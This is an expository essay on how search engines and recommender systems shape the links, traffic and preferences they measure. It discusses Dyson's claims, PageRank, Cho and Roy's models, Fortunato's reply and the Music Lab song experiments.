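# How search engines and recommendation systems shape the knowledge and preferences they index

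## The claim that the search engine is no longer a model

A search engine finds documents that match a query and puts them in order. A recommender picks songs, videos, products, posts or people for a user without a query, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that user will like. Both are ranking systems, meaning software that orders items for people to look at. They began as aids for finding things that people had already written, made or linked to. But when very many people rely on a ranking system, its ordering affects what they read, buy, link to and follow, and their behaviour becomes data for the next ordering. How far this effect goes is a question for sociology, economics, computer science and competition law. It might be limited to what people click on, or it might extend to what they write, whom they know and what they want.

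The historian of technology George Dyson took the most extreme position. In *Childhood's End*, a New Year's essay for the website Edge, Dyson (2019) argued that some companies' models have become the things they once modeled. Most people assume that one company has built a model of human knowledge that the public can query, that another has done the same for road traffic, and that a third has built a model of the social graph (the network of who is connected to whom) that people can join. Dyson wrote that the search engine once only described what people know, but now "it is human knowledge". In Dyson's account, once enough drivers use a live map, the map controls the traffic, and the only model of the traffic is the traffic itself. Similarly, the successful social network is the social graph. "No one is at the controls," Dyson wrote, rejecting the idea that an army of programmers is still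 in charge. Dyson also concluded that because the network is the graph, this is "a winner-take-all game", in which one firm ends up with nearly all the demand.

The essay is about 1,250 words long and contains no measurements. Its claims about control are also in tension. Dyson wrote that nobody is in charge, and shortly afterward that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. The two claims can perhaps be reconciled, since a company may control every part of a system and still lack a description of the whole good enough to predict what a change will do. But this is a much weaker claim than that nobody is in charge.

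### From a map to more than a map

Dyson's earlier account was more modest. After a visit to Google, he described the search engine in *Turing's Cathedral* (2005) as a new way of finding things in computer memory. An ordinary computer fetches data from a numbered address. Google had added a layer that finds data by its content, and the principle was simple: "it's a map". The map's owners might grow as rich as the Dutch merchants who kept the sea charts of the sixteenth century, but Dyson did not yet rank search with the invention of the stored-program computer. He expected the larger change to come later, when other programs began to act on the map's contents.

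Three years later, Dyson (2008) published *Engineers' Dreams*, a short story about Ed, an engineer who balances the load on Google's data centres. Ed notices that the company makes local copies of data that people's searches often bring together, so that the data end up physically close, and concludes that "Google was more than a map". In the story, users' searches rearrange the data they are searching. Because it is fiction, it shows how Dyson's thinking changed rather than how Google's data centres work.

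Dyson's 2012 book *Turing's Cathedral*, which shares its title with the earlier essay, gave the idea a plainer mechanism, the click. When people choose one result over another, their choice directly updates the search engine's state, adding slightly to the information it holds. Dyson likened this to Alan Turing's "oracle machine", a computer that at certain steps consults a source whose answers it cannot compute, with users as the oracle. In this version people are still outside the machine and supply what it lacks, but the January 2019 version no longer places them outside it.

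Dyson (2019) made the claim more carefully in *The Third Law*, published six weeks after his New Year's essay, *Childhood's End*. *The Third Law* describes how each model becomes a means of control. Sabre, the first real-time airline reservation system, started as a map of available seats and came to influence where and when airliners flew. A traffic map gives cars access in exchange for reports of their speed and position, so the drivers who consult it also supply its data. A social network spreads across a campus as a simple program and lets members update their own entries. To model knowledge, a system collects all the answers, invites questions, and records how the two connect. It first maps meaning and then "will start constructing meaning as well"; control comes "in time". *Childhood's End* had presented the change as complete, while *The Third Law* describes a process that may be only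 partly complete.

Dyson presented these claims as part of a theory that large networks of digital machines now behave as analog computers, working with continuous quantities instead of coded instructions. When Dyson (2019), in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, presented the theory to a group of scientists, the computer designer Daniel Hillis asked whether it made too much of the difference between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. The physicist Seth Lloyd added that Claude Shannon had settled the matter in the 1940s by showing that a continuous signal with noise and limited power and bandwidth is effectively digital. The claim about search engines depends little on this dispute, because a system can learn from the behaviour it has influenced whether its circuits are analog or digital.

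### Index, ranking and loop

Google's guide for website owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. There is no central register of web pages, so programs called crawlers discover new pages, largely by following links from pages they already know. Google analyses the pages they fetch and stores the results in the index, a database spread over thousands of computers. Crawlers do not visit every page they discover, Google does not index every page it processes, and where several pages have much the same content, it picks one to represent the group. When a user enters a query, the software finds matching pages in the index and orders them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location and language.

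An index of this kind looks very much like a model, because it is a selective record of something else and can be incomplete or out of date. *Sign at Google*, an essay on the writer James Gleick's website, argues against describing Google as the place where knowledge resides, because most of the time Google does not have the answers and is "the oracle of redirection". A search for "hamadryad", for example, returns a pointer to Wikipedia or a dictionary. This is a fair objection to Dyson's wording, though it was stronger before search engines began to write answers themselves. It does not refute the weaker claim that whoever orders the pointers affects which pages people read.

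A recommender, in the narrow sense, needs no query. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, uses "recommender system" more broadly, to include systems that order search results. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the basic design of the narrower kind. At each time step, the system estimates how relevant every item is to every user and shows each user a short list of the highest-scoring items. The user chooses something, and the system retrains on the choices from time to time.

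Search engines and recommenders therefore share a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes behaviour and the behaviour becomes its next input. Suppose that two recipes for the same soup are equally good:

1. The system ranks them, and for some accidental reason recipe A comes out above recipe B.
2. The ranking determines exposure, so that many people see A and few scroll as far as B.
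3. People behave accordingly. They click on A, cook it, and perhaps link to it.
4. Their clicks and links arrive as new data, which seem to show that people prefer A, and the system ranks again.

In this example, the evidence about people's taste in soup has changed, but their taste has not. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the technical literature, attributes the problem to the fact that only recommended items receive feedback. If engineers add that feedback to the training data, they widen the gaps in the system's information. If they add it to the test data, they distort the test as well, so a good score may partly reflect the system's own earlier choices. The review treats separately a loop in which users change their preferences in response to the system's suggestions, and either loop can occur without the other.

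It is well documented that search engines learn from their users. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), from the competition case against Google, quotes an internal document under the heading *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*. The document attributes the company's "magic" to a dialogue with its users, in which Google gives out some knowledge with each query and gets a little back. A Microsoft witness explained that a search engine can record whether earlier users clicked on a result and read it or came straight back, and use this to tell which results were good. The government chose these passages to win a case, but the judge's ruling on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), supports the main point. In the extracts printed in Search Engine Roundtable's *New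 Court Docs*, the court found that Google uses data about users at "every stage of the search process", from crawling to ranking.

### How strongly a model can act on the world

Sociologists call a model's influence on the thing it describes performativity. *The Performativity of Networks* (Healy, 2015) sets out the grades of performativity that Donald MacKenzie distinguished in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, his 2006 book on finance. Performativity is generic when people outside academia, such as traders and policymakers, use a theory. It is effective when their use of the theory changes what happens. In the strongest grade, Barnesian performativity (after the sociologist Barry Barnes), using the theory makes the world fit it better. MacKenzie calls the reverse, when using a model makes the world fit it worse, counterperformativity.

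MacKenzie's best case for the Barnesian grade is the pricing of options. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price, within a certain time. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula calculates what the price of an option should be, and one of its inputs is volatility, or how much the share price moves. Running the formula backwards gives the volatility implied by the price at which an option actually trades. If the formula is right, all options on the same share should imply the same volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line. In 1985 Mark Rubinstein tested the formula by checking whether the line was flat.

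Meanwhile, traders in Chicago were using the formula to make money. Fischer Black, one of its inventors, sold them sheets of theoretical option values to consult on the trading floor. In a practice called spreading, they looked for pairs of options on the same share in which one was cheap relative to the other. These mismatches were the departures from the flat line. The traders wanted a profit, as they had before they used the formula, but their trades tended to remove the mismatches. So the formula may have passed its main test partly because the people using it were removing the evidence against it.

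Healy stresses that MacKenzie is cautious even here. MacKenzie regards the evidence as circumstantial and writes that there is "no way of being certain" that adopting the formula improved its fit. Not just any formula would have worked, either. If a formula had contained a serious mistake, whoever spotted it could have profited, and traders would soon have dropped the formula. The subtitle of MacKenzie's book refers to how financial models shape markets, and Healy comments, "To shape is not to create or determine." Healy's article then extends the argument from finance to the theory of social networks.

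Dyson's claim goes beyond the top of this scale. Even Barnesian performativity requires a model separate from the world, so that somebody can measure the difference between them before and after the model is used. If the search engine is itself human knowledge, there is no difference to measure.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Engineers have modeled the traffic map more explicitly than the other examples, but their models supply only half of what Dyson's argument needs. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a main road with a stalled vehicle on it and a slower bypass. Drivers received the current travel time for the main road, but this figure could be no more recent than the last car to finish the route, so it described the conditions that car had met. When the reported time was long, drivers took the bypass until the main road cleared and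 the reported time fell, and then they all returned, so travel times on the main road swung sharply. The results were better when drivers responded to a forecast of their own travel time, based on how many vehicles were on the main road as they set out.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, showed mathematically that widespread use of routing apps can produce the same kind of swing, with drivers switching back and forth between highways. They proposed regulating how quickly drivers react. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) found, counterintuitively, that giving the information to only a fraction of drivers can prevent this sort of congestion. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) modelled traffic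 that does settle into a stable state, but it can be a poor one in which some cars never get through and queue at the origin. This depends on the share of drivers who follow the app.

In all of these theorems and simulations the map changes the traffic, but the traffic settles down only in some of them. A prediction that a road will be fast can also send everybody onto it and make it slow. Such a prediction is counterperformative, and it is odd to describe the outcome as control. The prediction is also false, which would be impossible if the map and the traffic were the same thing. A forecast that allowed for its own effect might come true, and computer scientists have since worked out when such a forecast, called a fixed point, exists.

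### Five claims in one

Dyson makes at least five claims in a few sentences without separating them. The claims differ in strength, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a ranking system changes what people click on. High-ranked items do get more clicks, but that alone doesn't show the ranking caused them, since a competent system puts the better items on top. A better test is to move the same item up and down at random. If it gets more clicks when placed higher, there is position bias, a tendency to click on an item because it is placed high, regardless of its merit. If it gets about the same number of clicks in any position, the ranking mostly reflects what people would have chosen anyway.

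A stronger claim is that ranking systems change what people write, what they link to and whom they befriend. A test of this claim must measure something people make, such as a link on their own page or a tie to another person, and compare it with what they would have made otherwise. A feature that reaches only some users, or arrives on a known date, can provide that comparison. The claim fails if links and friendships keep growing just as they did before. It also fails, less obviously, if the system merely predicted ties that were about to form anyway.

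Preference shaping means a lasting change in what a person wants. A person may watch what a system offers without any such change, so researchers have to measure preferences after the exposure ends and, ideally, in a setting where the system doesn't choose the options. If clicks change but attitudes don't, that counts against the claim that the system shapes preferences, provided the study was large enough to detect a change that would matter. Changes in belief need separate treatment. Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol and forms a new belief has used a reference work successfully, and it would be strange to count this as a loss of control over their own thought.

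Dyson also infers that ranking systems concentrate markets, but this is a different kind of claim and the inference is missing a step. He may mean that a rival cannot copy something that has become the original, but people can belong to two social networks, and a second search engine can crawl the same web. The court in the Google case described a more ordinary mechanism, a data feedback effect in which more user data improves the search results and better results attract more users. This would work just as well if the search engine were still a model. Evidence for the effect would be that a rival with good software but few users falls behind because it lacks data, and catches up once it has the data. The effect explains less if the leader's position depends on contracts, default settings or better engineering, or if leaders regularly lose their place. A claim about concentration also needs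 to specify the market, because a few songs can take most of the listening while several firms compete to recommend them.

The last claim, which gives the essay its force, is that nothing independent is left for the system to model. Taken literally, this can be refuted by a single thing outside the system that the system can be wrong about, such as traffic that doesn't match the forecast or a page that Google has never indexed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* assumes some independence from the system, because users in its model sometimes choose without the recommender from items they know about. But people may know about those items because of an earlier recommendation. The claim is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. Some share of the clicks, links and texts that a ranking system learns from would have been the same if the system had never existed, and Dyson's claim gets closer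 to the truth as that share falls towards zero. Researchers cannot estimate the share from the system's logs alone. They need people, places or periods that the system did not reach, and these become harder to find as the system is more widely used.

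## Search engines and the growth of the web, 1998 to 2006

Web links held a great deal of information about what people valued before any search engine made much use of it. People who added a link had usually looked at the target page and thought it worth pointing to. In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, Brin and Page (1998), two computer scientists at Stanford, described a prototype called Google that used these judgements to rank pages. It covered at least 24 million pages. Keyword matching alone was working badly by then. In November 1997, only one of the four top commercial search engines listed itself among the first ten results for its own name.

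### How PageRank turns links into a score

The ranking method, PageRank, extends an idea from academic publishing, where a paper that many others cite counts as important. Brin and Page made two changes to simple counting. A link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one, and a page with many outgoing links divides its influence among them. The score of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

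where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T1) is the number of links going out of T1, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores. A computer can solve it by giving each page a score of 1 and applying the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

Take a web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A:

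| Page | Links in from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| B | A | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| C | A and B | 1 | 1.43 | 1.06 | 1.19 |

In the first round, B gets 0.15 + 0.85 × ½, or about 0.58, because A divides its score between two links. C, which has two incoming links, ends with the highest score. A and B have one incoming link each, but A's final score is almost twice B's because C has a high score and links only to A. A fourth page with no incoming links would score 0.15, the minimum, regardless of its quality.

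Brin and Page also explained the score as a model of behaviour. A "random surfer" keeps clicking on links and now and then gets bored and starts again on a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps 15% of the time, and a page's PageRank reflects how often the surfer lands on it. (They wrote that the scores add up to one, as probabilities must. With the formula as printed they average one, so each score has to be divided by the number of pages.)

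Brin and Page called PageRank an "objective measure" of a page's citation importance. How well that description fits depends on how the linking authors found the page. If a thousand authors come across a page separately and link to it, their links are something like a thousand independent opinions. If they all found it at the top of the same search results, they may still have liked it, but they never saw most of the alternatives, so their links partly repeat the ranking. This was hardly a problem in 1998, when Google was a prototype and few authors could have found anything through it, but it became one as Google succeeded. Frieze, Vera and Chakrabarti (2006), in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, wrote that search engines had at first merely observed and exploited the web's links, but were now "unquestionably influencing" how those links grew.

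### The fear of a "Googlearchy"

The political version of this concern predates Google's dominance. In *Shaping the Web*, Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and favor others, partly by design and partly by accident, and that this runs against the web's open architecture and the ideals that had won it support. They doubted that market competition would correct the problem. According to *Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article, they feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm the other voices. They wanted search engines to disclose their ranking rules in full and engineers to develop more egalitarian ones.

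Matthew Hindman, a political scientist, studied links between political sites. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice *Does the Web Democratize Politics?*, he found that the vast majority of sites link to only a handful of others, and concluded that a few "market leaders" dominated political discussion online. The links followed a power law, in which most sites have very few and a few have an enormous number. Critics began to call the supposed rule of heavily linked sites "Googlearchy". The main point of dispute became whether links and traffic are interchangeable, as the notice implies by moving from one to the other in the same sentence.

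Physicists had already explained the inequality of links with a process called preferential attachment, in which each new page is more likely to link to pages that already have many links. This rich-get-richer process can happen without search engines, because people who browse by following links mostly come across well-linked pages. Inequality alone was therefore not evidence against search engines, and the Googlearchy argument had to show that search made the web more unequal than browsing would have.

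### Sixty-six years instead of one

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, tried to show this with a crawl and two mathematical models. For the crawl, they downloaded 154 websites twice over seven months, collecting between 4.6 and 5 million pages each time. They sorted the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both datasets, including pages they knew only from links, into ten equal groups by number of incoming links, and counted how many links each group gained. The top 20% of pages gained about 8 million links, more than 70% of all new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

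The pattern is less clear in proportional terms, since link counts grew by a larger percentage for pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles than for pages in the top 20%. The crawl also missed any link from outside the 154 sites, and the comparison left out pages created between the two visits, the kind that most concerned Cho and Roy. More importantly, preferential attachment without any search engine would also send most new links to pages at the top. Cho and Roy acknowledged that they could not stop people from using search engines to see what would happen, so they turned to theory.

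Both of their models follow a single new page. Its quality, Q, is the probability that a person who visits it will like it. Its popularity, P, is the fraction of all web users who currently like it. Each visit could be by any user, so as the page becomes known, more of its visits come from people who have seen it before. This gives

growth in P = c × Pᵏ × (Q − P)

where Pᵏ represents the number of visits, Q − P is the chance that a visitor is new to the page and will like it, and c is a constant. The models differ only in k.

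In the first model everyone surfs at random and nobody searches. Visits are then proportional to popularity, so k is 1, and popularity follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau. In the second model people find pages only through one search engine, which ranks by popularity. Cho and Roy worked out k for this case from two measured regularities:

1. In the logs of the search engine AltaVista, the number of clicks on a result fell with its rank R roughly as R^(−3/2).
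2. In a crawl of about 100 million pages, a page's rank was related to its PageRank, which they used as the measure of popularity, roughly as P^(−3/2).

Substituting the second relation into the first makes visits proportional to (P^(−3/2))^(−3/2), which is P^(9/4). Suppose that 90% of users like one page and 10% like another. Surfers visit the first page 9 times as often as the second, while searchers visit it 9^(9/4), or about 140, times as often.

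The exponent matters most for a page that almost nobody knows. Cho and Roy imagined a page that everyone likes once they visit it, but that only one user in 100 million likes at the start. They kept the total number of visits to all pages the same in both models. The page reached full popularity within 25 units of time under random surfing but took 1,650 under search, 66 times as long. Under search, it stays almost unknown for nearly all of that time because it initially gets about 1/2,000 as many visits as it would from random surfers. Once it ranks high enough, its popularity rises to the maximum almost at once.

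The widely repeated figure of 66 depends heavily on the starting point. If ten users in 100 million like the page at first instead of one, the same equations show it taking about 93 units of time to become popular under search and 23 under surfing, or only about four times as long. If a hundred do, the times are about 5 and 20, so the page becomes popular sooner under search. The model therefore predicts a severe penalty for pages that are almost completely unknown and an advantage for pages with a modest following. Cho and Roy tested the surfing model against one real site, Google, whose audience followed an S-curve from 1998 to 2003. To match the data, they had to assume that one user in 200,000 liked Google at the start, 500 times the initial popularity of their imaginary page. They had no comparable test of the search model.

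Their models also left out authors linking to the pages they find, which would complete the feedback loop. Frieze and colleagues added this step in a model where each new page contains a fixed number of links. For each link, the author chooses with some probability from a search engine's short list of the most-linked pages, and otherwise from the whole web. Either way, pages with more links are more likely to be chosen. Frieze and colleagues proved that the list soon stops changing and that every page on it keeps a constant share of all the links ever made, even as the web grows without limit. If authors find a fifth of their links through the search engine, the listed pages eventually receive about a third of all links, and if they find 60% that way, about three quarters. Under ordinary preferential attachment, without the search engine, the share held by any such short list shrinks towards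 zero.

This theorem is a precise version of the claim that a search engine can create the structure it was built to measure. But it assumes a web with a single query, where everyone sees the same list of results.

### Less traffic at the top than either model predicts

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues addressed that assumption in the main reply, *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). They first checked the existing models against actual traffic, using data on 28,164 sites. Of these, 26,124 came from Yahoo's random page service and the other 2,040 were among the most visited on the web. Yahoo supplied the number of links to each site's main page. Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar, supplied each site's share of page views over three months.

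They also recalculated Cho and Roy's exponent with their own data. They found a similar relation between rank and clicks but a weaker one between PageRank and rank, which lowered the exponent from 2.25 to about 1.8. With either value, traffic should rise faster than links. A site with ten times as many links as another should get ten times the traffic if people surf at random, and about 60 to 180 times the traffic if they search. In the data, it got about six times the traffic over part of the range, and traffic rose even more slowly with links among the most-linked sites. Heavily linked sites still had more visitors, but fewer than either model predicted.

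Fortunato and colleagues explained the gap by the variety of things people search for. A real query matches only a small part of the web, whereas Cho and Roy had in effect ranked all pages in one list. A page that ranks millionth overall may come first among the twelve pages about a particular species of moth. If clicks are proportional to R^(−1.6), where R is a page's rank, the first page in a list of a million gets about four billion times as many clicks as the last, while the first in a list of ten gets only 40 times as many. If each query matches one page in a thousand, the thousand most popular pages on the web all have about the same chance of a click, because they rarely appear in the same list.

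Queries vary widely in how many pages they match, so Fortunato and colleagues measured the number of matches for 200,000 real AltaVista queries and then simulated 4.5 million queries on a web of a million pages. The simulated curve had the same shape as the real one over four orders of magnitude, including the flattening at the top. They had to shift it along both axes to fit the data, so the model accounts for the curve's shape but not the amount of traffic. They also assumed that a popular page is no more likely than an obscure one to match a given query. If popular pages are longer or cover more topics, they will appear in more result lists, and the effect will be weaker.

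A 2005 preprint, Fortunato and Flammini's *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, had drawn a bolder conclusion from the same data. It stated that search engines have "an egalitarian effect", sending more traffic to less popular sites than random surfing would. It also described the data as showing "referral traffic from search engines", although Alexa had counted all page views, however people arrived. The version published a year later dropped both phrases. It said that search engines "partially mitigate" the rich-get-richer pattern and give new sites a better chance if they are about specific topics that people look for. It also acknowledged other explanations. For example, people may not bother to link to a famous site that anyone can find with a search engine, and may prefer to link to pages that are harder to find. Links would then understate the popularity of famous sites and overstate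 that of obscure ones, regardless of where search engines send people. But on its own, this habit would make traffic rise faster with links, not more slowly, so it is a weak alternative to the main explanation.

In the published version, Fortunato and colleagues still maintained that search engines direct less traffic to highly linked pages than surfing would, but their data cannot establish this. The data are a cross-section of many sites during one period. Nobody had measured traffic on a comparable web without search engines, so the comparison was with a theoretical surfer. Real people without search engines might have behaved differently, and they would also have used bookmarks, emails and directories such as Yahoo's. The links counted in the study had also accumulated over several years in which page authors were already using search engines. By 2005, according to an industry executive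 cited in the paper, search engines were sending more visitors to pages than links from other pages were. If search had already changed who linked to whom, comparing traffic with links would miss that part of its influence.

The two sets of measurements are compatible. Cho and Roy counted which pages gained links over seven months, and Fortunato and colleagues counted how much traffic sites with a given number of links received. The top 20% of pages could gain most new links while getting less traffic per link than the rest. The reply does weaken the prediction that traffic rises much faster than links. The 66-year delay and the frozen list of top pages both depend on the assumption that everyone looks at the same ranking, which poorly describes how people search. The assumption may still be roughly right for a very common query, such as the name of a disease, where many authors see the same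 ten results.

Fortunato and colleagues also mention a study by Qiu and others, which found that search engines led people to visit about 20% more pages than surfing alone. This finding is more relevant to the argument because it concerns the pages people visit rather than the links they create. But it doesn't show whether attention as a whole became more concentrated, since each person can visit more pages while everyone converges on the same ones.

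### Giving new pages a chance

If popularity ranking does hide good new pages, a search engine could counter this simply by moving a few untested pages up the results at random, as Pandey, Roy, Cho and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. They argued for this because it would benefit users, not because it would be fairer to website owners. A search engine that shows only established pages collects no evidence about which new ones are better, so its users get worse results than they could. Showing too many new pages also makes results worse, because most of them are not very good and displace better ones.

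In Pandey and colleagues' scheme, the search engine shuffles the pages that no monitored user has visited and ranks the rest by popularity as usual. For each place in the results, it has a 10% chance of taking the next page from the shuffled list and a 90% chance of taking the next page from the popularity ranking. The first result can be exempt, since somebody who searches for "Carnegie Mellon" expects the university's home page at the top. Pandey and colleagues thought most users would not notice that about one result in ten came from the shuffled list.

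They tried a simpler version on real people. They built a site of several thousand pages, each with a joke or quotation, and asked 962 volunteers to rate how funny the items were over 45 days. A notice told visitors that the items were listed from funniest to least funny, as rated by users. One randomly chosen group saw the items ranked strictly by popularity. For the other group, new items entered just below position 20. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group.

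This experiment is the best evidence from the period that ranking by popularity can hold back good material, because people were assigned to rankings at random. But its conditions differed greatly from those of web search. People can judge a joke in seconds, and they had come to browse, whereas someone looking for a train timetable has little use for an untested page. The other evidence for random promotion comes from simulations that adopt Cho and Roy's assumptions, including that every query on a topic returns every page about it. Even in these simulations, strict popularity ranking did less harm when a topic had few pages. That agrees with Fortunato and colleagues' argument about specific queries, and it suggests that random promotion would help most on topics with many pages. Random promotion was unnecessary when pages received very many visits, because users found the good pages anyway.

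Pandey and colleagues also argued that even the owner of the world's most popular search engine could not run a proper test on the live web, because each setting it tried would leave "large-scale and indelible artifacts" in the web's links and in the popularity of pages. The owner would then be testing a second setting on a web that the first had altered. This is a strong objection to changing the ranking for everyone and comparing before and after. It is a weaker objection to changing the results for a random group of users and measuring what they click on, although such an experiment would miss most of the effect on links, since everyone shares the same web.

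### One query at a time

Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, objected to how both sides had measured the problem. Granka, who worked at Google and was also at Stanford, argued that total traffic mostly reflects mass tastes, which search engines did not create and cannot be expected to change. Granka preferred to treat each query as a separate market, since a search for "obama health care plan" may bring up sources that would never appear in a search for "obama". Granka also thought critics overrated PageRank, which was only one factor in ranking, along with the words on the page and people's behaviour. A page at the top might lose its place if visitors spent little time on it, and in experiments that reversed the order of results, people chose lower ones more often.

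The point about separate markets is sound and resembles Fortunato and colleagues' explanation of their traffic data. Granka was less fair to random promotion, describing it as forcing in lower-ranked results "just for the sake of 'diversity'", whereas Pandey and colleagues had justified it by its effect on the average quality of the pages people would see.

*Does Google shape what we know?*, a section of a later book, goes further in Google's defence, arguing that search engines do not shape attention and "only channel it", since users determine the outcome. This distinction works for a reader who looks something up and moves on, but less well for an author who links to what the search engine has shown, because the search engine then uses that link as evidence in its next ranking.

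Granka wrote in 2010 that research on individual queries was "conspicuously lacking" and suggested what it might measure: who owns the sites in the top 10 or 20 results, how much new information each result adds to those above it, and how often the top results change. The last measure comes closest to testing for entrenchment. If the same ten pages about diabetes stayed at the top for years while better new ones went unnoticed, Cho and Roy's fear would be justified for that query. But the pages might also stay at the top because they are the best available. To find out, researchers would have to show people the newer pages and see whether they preferred them.

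## Charts, recommendations and the making of hits, from 2006

The early debate about search engines relied on models because nobody can reset the web and let it grow again under a different ranking. But researchers can run a small market several times and see whether the same items win each time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), then at Columbia University, did this with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Hit songs, books and films sell many times more than the average, which suggests that they are clearly better, and the researchers wanted to explain why experts still regularly fail to pick them in advance. Eight publishers, for example, turned down the first Harry Potter book. If people copy each other's choices, hits could be both very large and very hard to predict.

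### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

The experiment, called Music Lab, ran on a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. Salganik and colleagues had taken the songs from a site where bands post their own music, leaving out bands that toured widely. They showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognised a single band or song.

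The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called "worlds", also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately, so each was a different history of the same market. About 700 people entered each world, and about 1,400 joined the independent group.

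Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 participants in all, mostly American teenagers and young adults. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in random order, so only the download counts showed which were popular. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, like a chart. The independent group saw a random order both times.

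To measure inequality, they used the Gini coefficient. If m is a song's market share, meaning its fraction of all downloads, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S² × m̄)

where S is the number of songs and m̄ is the average share. G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has everything. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, reported that G ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those of the second. In the second experiment's independent group, it was 0.19. Even the most equal world with a chart was more unequal than the most unequal world with a grid.

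They also measured each song's unpredictability, which they defined as the difference in its market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with shares of 2%, 5% and 11% in three worlds would have differences of 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so its score would be 6. The market's unpredictability was the average of its songs' scores. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the chart than with the grid, although this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

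Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues defined quality as a song's market share in the independent group, where nobody could see what others had chosen. Salganik and Watts later preferred the word "appeal", since a popular song isn't necessarily a good one. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The shares of the best songs varied most, so failures were easier to predict than hits. When Salganik and Watts averaged the results over all eight worlds, the songs' success was strongly related to their appeal. Each world's chart therefore reflected both taste and luck. But a person in only one world couldn't tell how much of a song's success was luck, and the same is true in real markets, which have only one history.

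The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them. People were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, and 36% of participants in the first were female, against 74% in the second. The second experiment also made two changes at once, making the download counts more noticeable and putting popular songs at the top. About 20% of visitors listened to the most popular song when the songs were in a grid, and almost 50% did when it was at the top of the chart. MIT News reported a reanalysis by MIT researchers suggesting that the order of the songs may have contributed as much to unpredictability as the download counts. Separating the two effects would have required a list sorted by downloads with the counts hidden. The grid does show that counts have some effect even when songs are not ordered by popularity, but a music service that hid its counts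 and kept its chart might change very little.

Luck also mattered so much because people sampled so few songs. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with an older and more international group of 2,930 people, recruited mainly by email. In the worlds with a chart, these people listened to about seven songs each on average, twice as many as before. Inequality was about the same, but unpredictability was lower, probably because appealing songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The new audience also liked different music. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but it came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

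### Two songs in an urn

A simple mathematical model, usually described as drawing balls from an urn, shows how equally good songs can end up with very different audiences. Suppose songs A and B start with one download each. Each new listener downloads one of them, and the chance that it is A equals A's share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either. If that listener chooses A, A leads by 2 to 1, and the next listener chooses A with probability 2/3. After two listeners, the possibilities are:

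- both chose A, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3;
- each song gained one download, with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3;
- both chose B, with probability 1/3.

All possible totals are equally likely, however many people take part. Any particular sequence of n choices in which k people choose A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k choices of A is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 98 listeners, A has anywhere from 1 to 99 of the 100 downloads, with equal probability. About one time in five, one of the songs has at least 90 of them. If the listeners had tossed coins instead, the totals would nearly always be close to 50 each.

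When attraction is proportional to popularity, A's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so no song gets a monopoly. Early luck largely determines that value. If A leads by 70 to 30 after 100 downloads, its final share will very probably be between 60% and 80%. On average, A's share doesn't grow from there.

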